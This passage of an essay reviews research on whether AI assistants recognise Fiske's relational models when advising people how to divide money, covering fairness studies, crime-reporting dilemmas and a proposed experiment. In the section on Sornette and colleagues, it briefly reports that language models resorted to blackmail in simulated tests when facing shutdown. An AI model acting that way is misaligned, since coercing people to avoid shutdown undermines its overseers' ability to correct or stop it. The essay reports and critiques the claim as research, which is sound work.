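Often the system can simply ask. If asking carries a penalty of 1 unit for time and annoyance, and the answer is reliable, asking is better than either suggestion in the table. With the same penalties, it remains the best choice whenever the probability of communal sharing is between 10% and 75%, and outside that range the system is sure enough to act without asking.

The question should be about what people do. Fiske compares relational models to grammar because people can use the present perfect progressive without being able to name it. Few users could say whether they are in an equality matching relationship, but most could say what they did with the money last time, or whether they agreed on anything before starting work. Questions about behavior can still be leading. "How many hours did each of you work?" implies that hours should count. "Is there anything I should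 know about how you usually handle money?" is vaguer but less leading.

Asking can also be a way to avoid deciding. Fiske and Tetlock describe an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger in which people played drug regulators. When they were publicly accountable for approving a drug that would save many lives but kill some patients, far more of them wanted to wait a year, although they had been told there was almost no chance of finding a safer drug in that time. An assistant that asks a fourth question when no answer would change its suggestion is putting off a decision in much the same way.

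A system can also offer several divisions and explain that one pays for the hours worked, another keeps the friends even and a third covers everyone's bills. This lets the friends recognise their own way of doing things, but it has two drawbacks. Fiske and Tetlock argue that merely making certain comparisons explicit can weaken a relationship, so the hourly figures might upset friends who would never have thought of them. Also, Ana does best if they divide the money by hours, Ben if they split it equally and Chloe if they go by need, so a list of amounts gives each of them a reason to argue for a different division. The system could reduce that risk by asking them to agree on the basis for the division before it shows them any sums.

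### When the parties disagree

Ana's answers show how she sees the relationship. Fiske argues that people can coordinate only if they all understand the arrangement the same way and know that the others do too. Suppose Ana is certain that the work was a job and Chloe is certain that the three were helping each other out. A system that pooled their answers might give market pricing and communal sharing 0.5 each and conclude that the relationship was ambiguous, but more evidence would only confirm that the two women disagree.

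To represent this, a system needs a probability for each combination of views. With three people and three models, there are 27 combinations, and everyone agrees in only three of them. Most groups of friends probably fall into one of those three, since members of a society usually agree on which model applies. But the system shouldn't assume agreement after hearing from one person.

Finding out what the disagreement is about also helps. Fiske and Tetlock use marriage as an example. For generations most European and American families combined authority ranking with communal sharing. Many couples now prefer equality matching, and some people advocate market pricing, so a husband and wife may want different models. But two people who both want equality matching can still quarrel about whether making peanut butter sandwiches every time counts as a fair turn at cooking. Fiske and Tetlock note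 that people in such a dispute may not realise they are using the same model. Pointing this out could help Ana and Ben if both want to be even, but Ana wants to count an old debt and Ben doesn't.

If the models conflict, choosing the most probable one means taking sides. Fiske and Tetlock suggest a procedure for public bodies that would avoid this. Each member works out and defends at least one solution under each of the four models, and says publicly why a reasonable person might favour it. Three friends with 1,200 euros could use a shorter version, in which Ana would make the best case for dividing by need and Chloe the best case for dividing by hours. Fiske and Tetlock offer no test of the procedure, and it would be tedious for a small sum.

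However, no procedure is entirely neutral. Fiske and Tetlock also hypothesise that people tend to choose the model that matches the way they decide. A vote would favour equality, a search for consensus would favour communal sharing, and a ruler's decree would favour rank. If they are right, an assistant that suggests a quick vote makes an equal split of 400 euros each more likely. It should at least ask the friends how they want to decide.

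### When a suggestion changes the relationship

A proposed division can also change the relationship, as Josip's choice between an envelope and a payslip might. Fiske and Tetlock describe a car pool whose members take equal turns. A newcomer with a Mercedes offers to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth, because her car is more comfortable. Her offer suggests that she doesn't understand what taking turns means, so the others are more likely to wonder whether they want her in the car pool than to work out whether a ride in her car is worth 8/5 of a ride in theirs.

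An assistant's suggestion could have a similar effect on Ana's friends. If she forwards a table of hourly shares to Ben and Chloe, they may not care who made it, but they will see that Ana thought it worth sending. They may start recording their hours, and next time they would have a precedent for dividing by the hour.

Wording can limit the damage. Fiske and Tetlock point out that the same payment can mean very different things in different relationships, and that a commission could ban a market in organs but still give donors money as an award for community spirit. The 320 euros Ana gets above an equal share might be easier to accept as thanks for her long evenings than as 12 euros an hour. But an assistant that computed a wage and called it a thank-you would be hiding that from Chloe, like the officials Fiske and Tetlock describe who hide unpopular trade-offs behind vague talk of shared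 values. It would be more honest to say that the money is divided by hours, that this basis applies only to this payment, and that the friends may prefer another.

The effect on the relationship also makes it harder for the system to learn from its mistakes. Suppose it wrongly guesses market pricing, and the friends reluctantly accept the hourly shares and divide the next payment the same way. Its records will then contain two payments that fit market pricing. A designer who used those records to check the system would count the original mistake as a success. To avoid this, the designer would need to know how the friends divided money before they first asked the system.

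## What language models do when the relationship changes

Most people can divide a restaurant bill sensibly with a friend, a boss or a stranger without having heard of communal sharing, because they have seen it done many times. Language models learn from novels, contracts, advice columns and court reports, which describe far more relationships than anyone could live through, so a model may have learned the same norms without a theory. In that case, building Fiske's four models into an AI system would bring no benefit and would add a step that could go wrong.

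Researchers can test this view by changing only the relationship in a question. If a language model has learned the norms, its answers should change roughly as people's answers do.

### Who can say what to whom

The best early evidence is about what people say to each other rather than how they divide money. In *Your spouse needs professional help*, Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023) studied whether the same message is appropriate in different relationships. "You're so grown up now!" is fine from a grandparent but not from an employee to a boss. They listed 49 relationships and collected 12,236 judgments on 5,299 messages, some from Reddit and some written by the annotators. A message counted as inappropriate if the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable.

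The judgments come from only five annotators, who also wrote the study. When two of them rated the same messages, they agreed only moderately at first (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46), but agreement rose to 0.92 after they discussed what each message meant. So they mostly shared the norms but had read the messages differently. An assistant that sees only a few lines of text could also misread them.

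Jurgens and colleagues then trained several small language models on these judgments. The best, Flan-T5 XL, found 74% of the inappropriate messages in the test set, and 67% of the messages it flagged were inappropriate. This gave it an F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.40 for random labels. Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a message is regardless of who is speaking to whom, scored 0.16.

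This is good evidence that a model can learn relationship norms from examples, but not that it can learn them from ordinary text alone, because Flan-T5 XL had also trained on 9,107 of the annotators' judgments. To find out how far the learning carried over, Jurgens and colleagues left one category of relationship at a time out of training and tested the model on it.

The model did badly on family relationships, or social ones such as friends and neighbours, when these were left out of its training data. This is a problem for the direct-learning view. A model that has learned how students speak to teachers and employees to bosses ought to have some idea of how a child speaks to a parent, since all three relationships involve rank. Fiske's theory would group them together, but the model apparently had not learned to do so.

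The model did better on organisational relationships, roles such as doctor and patient, and fans and their heroes, even though its training data did not include them. Jurgens and colleagues suggest that it had mainly learned which topics belong to which relationship. Doctors and patients talk about a narrow range of things, so almost anything else sounds wrong. The measure may also explain some of the success, because F1 tended to be higher for relationships in which many messages were inappropriate. Today's models are much larger and may transfer better, but unfamiliar relationships are still the obvious place to look for failures.

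Jurgens and colleagues applied their model to 47,801 lines of film dialogue. It estimated that about 19% of the lines that were appropriate as spoken would be inappropriate in some other relationship, so most talk is fine between almost anyone. Whether a division of money is appropriate probably depends more on the relationship. When Ana, Ben and Chloe had 1,200 euros to share, no single split suited all four relational models.

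### The claim that models have learned all four structures

In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) make the bolder claim that a language model trained on human writing will reproduce all four relational models, because that writing is full of communal sharing, authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing. If they are right, Fiske's theory would describe what the language model has already learned, and nobody would need to add it. Sornette is also one of the two researchers who tried to prove that there could be just four relational models.

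Sornette and colleagues think that most everyday writing is cooperative, which makes communal sharing and equality matching the usual defaults. Training with human feedback strengthens those defaults but doesn't remove the other patterns. Under threat, scarcity or very unequal power, authority ranking and market pricing may take over. Their main example is blackmail, which they see as a mixture of the two: one party imposes terms, as a superior might, and offers silence in exchange for something. They cite reports that language models resorted to blackmail in simulated tests where someone was about to shut them down.

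Sornette and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no experiment of their own to support it. A model could also produce blackmail because its training data included many thrillers, or because blackmail served the goal it had been given, without having learned four general structures. They add that mathematics shows repeated interactions converging on the four forms. If they mean Favre and Sornette's 2015 proof, the claim is too strong, because the proof sorts possible interactions into categories and does not show that relationships tend towards any of them.

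Even if a model has all four structures, it may not apply them in the right situations. People write down prices and contracts more readily than who ate what at a shared meal, and a village like Josip's may hardly appear in the training text. So a model could describe communal sharing accurately and still fail to identify a particular family as practising it.

Suppose Ben can block the payment to Ana and Chloe until they agree on a split. If Sornette and colleagues are right, a language model negotiating for Ben should ask for more money than it would without that power, even if the hours, needs and seniority stay the same. This would be easy to test with several levels of power.

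### Predicting what people do and deciding what to do

A language model can also predict how a relationship changes people's behaviour without taking the relationship into account in its own decisions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment about reporting crimes. In each prompt, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes have four levels of severity. Fraud, for example, ranges from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a departmental budget by $20,000.

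The researchers followed each scenario with one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?" They combined these questions with four levels of closeness and four of severity, and worded each of the 48 combinations in 27 ways. They gave the resulting 1,296 prompts to six language models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

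| Question | Average share of "yes" answers | Effect of closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | Above 90% | Small |
| Do people report it? | About 50% | Large |
| Do you report it? | Above 90% | Small |

When asked about a serious burglary by the witness's best friend, o3-mini answered that reporting it was right but that people wouldn't do so. It explained the first answer mostly in terms of justice and harm, and the second in terms of loyalty and betrayal. So the models represented the effect of friendship on what people do, but friendship hardly changed their answers about what they would do themselves.

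If the same happens with money, an assistant's advice could depend on how someone words the question. It might predict that three sisters would normally give most of $1,200 to the one who had lost her job, but suggest $400 each when asked what is fair. A designer who tested only its predictions would conclude that the assistant understood how sisters share money, and would not expect it to recommend an equal split.

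However, this result may not carry over to sharing. Most people agree that serious crimes should be reported, so closeness has little room to change the answer, but there is no such consensus that sisters should get equal shares. The wording is also a problem, because the culprit is the witness's best friend but the last question asks what *you* would do. A model that took "you" literally had no friend to protect, so it could reasonably ignore the friendship.

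The check against human answers is weak too. Four annotators judged whether someone *should* report the crime in 80 of the scenarios, and all four agreed in 61% of them. Their answers correlated well with the models' predictions of what people do, but that doesn't establish that the predictions were accurate, since people don't always do what they think someone should. The researchers acknowledge that they have no data on how people would behave in these scenarios.

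The gap between predictions and decisions may come partly from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The researchers compared four versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed in size and in this training. In all four, the share of crimes the model would report was closer to the share it rated as right to report than to the share it predicted people would report. But the versions differed widely. One would report 99% of the crimes and rated reporting as right for 99%. Another would report 53%, although it rated reporting as right for 84% and predicted that people would report only 11%. A designer would therefore have to test each model separately.

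### Dividing things between Person 1 and Person 2

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) did ask models to share out a few goods that could not be split but could be thrown away. They compared the answers of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B with people's answers in a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe.

Two of the ideas Hosseini and Khanna tested are easy to confuse. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. It is equitable if it minimizes the gap between the highest and lowest values people place on their own shares. In their example with three goods, Person 1 values A at 45, B at 20 and C at 35, and Person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25.

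| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Values to 1 and 2 | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 45 and 40 | Envy-free |
| C | A | 35 and 35 | Equitable |
| A | B and C | 45 and 65 | Best for the worse-off person |

In the first row, Person 1 values A more than B and Person 2 values B more than A, so neither wants to swap. In the second row, the two people are exactly equal, but Person 1 would rather have A and so envies Person 2. In the third row, the lower of the two values is as high as it can be, but Person 1 would rather have B and C, worth 55 together, than A.

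People chose exact equality much more often than the models did. In one task where it conflicted with the other ideas of fairness, 32.6% of people chose the exactly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. The models more often produced envy-free divisions, or ones that maximized total value. Their explanations suggest this is because they tended to hand out the goods one at a time, each to somebody who valued it highly, which rarely ends in exact equality.

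The models weren't good at using money to even things out either. In another task, three people each received one good, which gave them values of 45, 40 and 45, and there were 5 units of money to add. Giving all 5 to the second person makes everyone equal. 55.1% of human respondents did this, but GPT-4o did so in only 8% of its answers.

A change in the format reversed some of these results. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of ready-made divisions, GPT-4o picked the exactly equal one more than 60% of the time in every task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually picked it too. So these two models apparently favoured an equal division when they were shown one but rarely worked it out themselves. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B hardly ever chose it even from the menu. All four models are now old, and newer ones are much better at this kind of arithmetic, but an experiment that asks a model to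 choose between "by need" and "equally" may still get a different answer from one that asks for amounts.

Hosseini and Khanna did not vary the relationship between the recipients. They called them "Person 1" and "Person 2" in the prompts and did not say how they knew each other. They also told the models to care about particular kinds of fairness, and sometimes made the model one of the recipients, but neither change specified a relationship.

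Envy-freeness and equitability also can't distinguish between the four relational models when people are dividing cash. Suppose a euro is worth the same to Ana, Ben and Chloe. Anyone who got less than another would prefer the other's share, so only equal shares are envy-free. Equal shares are also the only equitable division. Both criteria therefore give them 400 euros each, whether they are siblings, soldiers or business partners. Need could affect the division if a euro were worth more to Chloe, but neither criterion takes account of hours worked or rank.

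### Pirates, siblings and refugees

A follow-up study, *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a test that changes the relationship. It puts language models in the position of someone who has already received a share. In the standard version, four pirates have found ten items of treasure. One pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and gets a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to that pirate, which is more than a proportional share of $59 (a quarter of $236). The model is asked whether the share is acceptable. In other versions, it can see what everyone received, or has to choose between keeping its share and swapping with another pirate.

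Han and colleagues gave the models the same questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. The models were stricter than the people. When a share met only a weaker standard of fairness, people accepted it about half the time, while the models with the most advanced reasoning almost never did. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, matched individual people's answers 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4.

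The researchers then replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors, refugees or simply "persons", and in some versions replaced the treasure with a prize or a box of disaster supplies. The models' judgments barely changed. This seems to count against the direct-learning view, because we would expect siblings and competitors to feel differently about getting less than someone else.

But the people in the earlier study had read only about pirates, so we don't know whether their answers would have changed either. The story also included little that would make being siblings matter. It didn't describe any sibling as cold and needing the jacket, as the eldest, or as having done most of the digging. Han and colleagues point out that the standards they tested leave out need and merit. Someone who believed firmly in sharing by need could not have applied that belief here.

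The published comparison of settings also omits one of the five versions of the task, in which players see how much the others value each share and can then offer to swap. In the pirate setting, a substantial proportion of people in that version made swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, while most of the models never did. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a model would give up the jacket for a sibling.

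Han and colleagues' analysis of three models' written reasoning supports the earlier point about wording. The models usually compared a share with a proportional or envy-free one when asked whether it was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when asked whether to swap. The question influenced which standard they used more than the division did, except when the division was envy-free. A designer's phrasing of a request could therefore lead an assistant to apply a distributive norm that nobody chose.

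### What Social Arena adds

Social Arena, the test by Wang and colleagues, builds its scenarios by combining Fiske's relational models with five other features, such as whether the setting is formal and whether the people's interests conflict. This gives 600 possible templates. A language model wrote situations from these templates, and 5,702 remained after filtering. Human annotators then compared replies by pairs of language models and cast 17,676 votes.

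The test shows a gap between understanding a situation and handling it well, and it also shows that performance depends on the type of relationship. The ranking of the 15 models was fairly stable within family scenarios, for instance, and within scenarios about superiors and subordinates, but a model's rank in one type poorly predicted its rank in another. An average over all relationships could therefore hide that a model advises colleagues well but families badly.

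None of this measures how models divide money. Some scenarios probably involve dividing something, since the templates allow for inheritance disputes, but the annotators judged the whole reply. They also followed general instructions that may not suit every relational model. One instruction was to reject a compromise that solves the immediate problem but makes the character look weak and causes trouble later. That is sensible advice for a buyer and a seller, but a relationship between sisters may call for giving way without keeping count.

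We could still learn more about Fiske's theory from the votes. Someone could group them by relational model and check whether language models do worse in communal scenarios than in market ones. They would first have to ask people which relational model they saw in each scenario, because a story written from a template marked "equality matching" may not read that way.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether AI judges could replace the annotators. In each of 152 cases, a judge had to decide which of two replies was better, or whether both were good or both were poor. Individual human annotators matched the experts' verdict 84% of the time. Four AI judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched it 43–45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So researchers shouldn't rely on one language model to decide whether another has divided money appropriately. When the replies are amounts,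 they can use simple subtraction to compare what the model suggested with what people chose.

### When an AI system makes the offer

People may also apply a different norm to a division because an AI system made it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, ran two experiments with 2,658 people in total in Britain and the United States. In the first, one person had £10 to divide with an anonymous stranger, and either chose the split personally or left it to a language model. Participants rated how socially appropriate each of the 11 whole-pound splits was. To study distributive norms, the experiment had to give participants a reason to report what they thought others would say, so they could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer.

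Participants rated the equal split as the most appropriate in both cases. But they rated eight of the 11 splits, those giving the stranger £0 to £7, as less appropriate when they came from a language model. Even the equal split's rating fell by about 0.2 points on a scale from −1 to 1. The stranger would receive the same £5 either way, so the objection can't be only to the amount. Perhaps people felt that the first person should have taken the trouble to decide.

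In the second experiment, the other player could reject an offer, leaving both with nothing. Participants thought it more appropriate to reject offers from a language model than from a person, and the difference was clearest for offers of more than half the money. But they objected no more to a language model rejecting an offer on someone's behalf than to a person doing so. Participants seem to mind AI systems proposing splits more than AI systems refusing bad ones.

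Friends or relatives might react more strongly than strangers, because leaving the decision to a machine could suggest that the relationship isn't worth the effort. Or they might react less strongly, if they had all agreed to ask an assistant. The experiments don't test either possibility. They suggest that researchers who want to know whether a language model has chosen the right norm should not tell people that the model chose the split, because the responses would then also reflect attitudes to AI.

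### An experiment that changes the relational model

No published study appears to have measured how a language model divides money when only the relational model changes and the people, the money and the other facts stay the same. In the multi-agent study that scored conversations on Fiske's models, the only task was to name the relationship.

A test could use Ana, Ben and Chloe again, with the same 1,200 euros and the same differences in hours, need and seniority. Every story should include these facts, because without them the model would have no basis for dividing the money differently when the relationship changes. The three sets of facts can be assigned to the three names in six ways, and using all six would keep the names from affecting the result.

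Studies of people suggest that a simpler game would not be enough. *When Are Social Ties Associated with Strategic Behavior?* (2026) reports a game in which one player decides how many coins to give another. Players with no tie to the recipient gave an average of 47.10 coins. Those with a strong tie gave 3.47 more, but the margin of error ran from 4.53 fewer to 11.47 more, so the tie may have had no effect. When neither player has worked harder or needs the money more, friends and strangers may both split the coins almost equally.

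The stories would show the relational model through details other than this payment. In the communal version, the three cook in one pot and have never worked out who paid for what. In the authority version, the other two wait for the senior person to choose a seat before they sit down. A rota on the fridge could suggest equality matching, and charging each other by the hour for help with moving house could suggest market pricing. A fifth version would give no clue about the relational model. No version should mention how the three usually divide money, because the language model would then only have to copy the answer.

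Each version would appear four times, with the people described as friends, siblings, flatmates or colleagues. Unusual combinations, such as siblings who charge each other by the hour, would be especially informative because they would show whether a language model relies on the word "siblings" or uses clues such as the hourly charges. Five sets of clues, four labels and six assignments of facts to names make 120 stories.

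The experiment would then compare different instructions.

| What the language model receives | What the result would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The story and the question | How well it does without any theory |
| A request to describe the relationship before answering | Whether extra attention to the relationship is enough |
| A list of four norms (need, rank, equality, proportion) | Whether it only needs to know the options |
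| Fiske's four models, each with its norm | Whether the theory helps |
| Four functions (care, transaction, hierarchy, mating) | Whether a rival description helps more |
| The correct relational model | How many mistakes remain once it knows the model |

The list of norms is the most important control. Fiske's schema includes the four norms, so it might improve the answers simply by mentioning need and rank as possible grounds for dividing money. If the plain list worked just as well, the theory of relationships would have added nothing. The functions come from Earp and colleagues, whose profiles predicted people's moral judgments better than closeness did, so they are a serious alternative to Fiske's schema. All the instructions should be about the same length.

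The whistleblower study suggests asking three separate questions: what these people would expect, what would be fair, and how the language model would divide the money if it were deciding. Asking each question ten times for each of 120 stories, under each of six sets of instructions, would produce 21,600 answers per language model and would not be very expensive.

Researchers should compare the answers with those of people, not with the divisions that Fiske's theory predicts, because the experiment would otherwise assume that the theory is correct. If 30 people divided the money in each story, and each person read 12 stories, 300 people would be enough. They should come from one country at first, and should say both what the three would expect and what they themselves consider fair. (Whether the expected division is just would remain a separate question.)

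A simple score is the number of euros that would have to change hands to turn the language model's division into the typical human one. Suppose people give Ana 200 euros, Ben 300 and Chloe 700 in a communal story. An equal split would be wrong by 300 euros, because Chloe would need 200 more from Ana and 100 more from Ben. Dividing by hours would be wrong by 580. Authority ranking fixes only the order of the shares, so in authority-ranking stories it would be better to check the order and note whether the language model suggests letting the senior person decide.

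People will also disagree. If half of them divide the money equally and half by need, a language model that always chooses one may look accurate while missing the disagreement. Researchers should therefore compare the whole range of answers as well as the typical one. They should also reword some stories without changing the relationship. If a new wording moves the split by 100 euros and a new relational model moves it by 110, the language model is hardly responding to the relationship.

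Suppose the average error is 150 euros with the question alone, 110 with the list of norms and 105 with Fiske's models. The list would account for nearly all the improvement, and a designer could leave the theory out. If Fiske's models reduced the error to 60 euros, they would be worth including. If the error were already 40 euros with the question alone, the direct-learning view would be right, at least for relationships as familiar as these.

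For that reason, the experiment also needs relationships that are absent from language models' training text. Researchers could invent a word for people who join the same boat crew on an imaginary island, and describe how crew members treat each other without saying how they divide a catch. A language model couldn't take the answer directly from its training text, so it would have to infer the division from the description, as Flan-T5 XL failed to do with families. Fiske's schema should help with this task if it helps at all.
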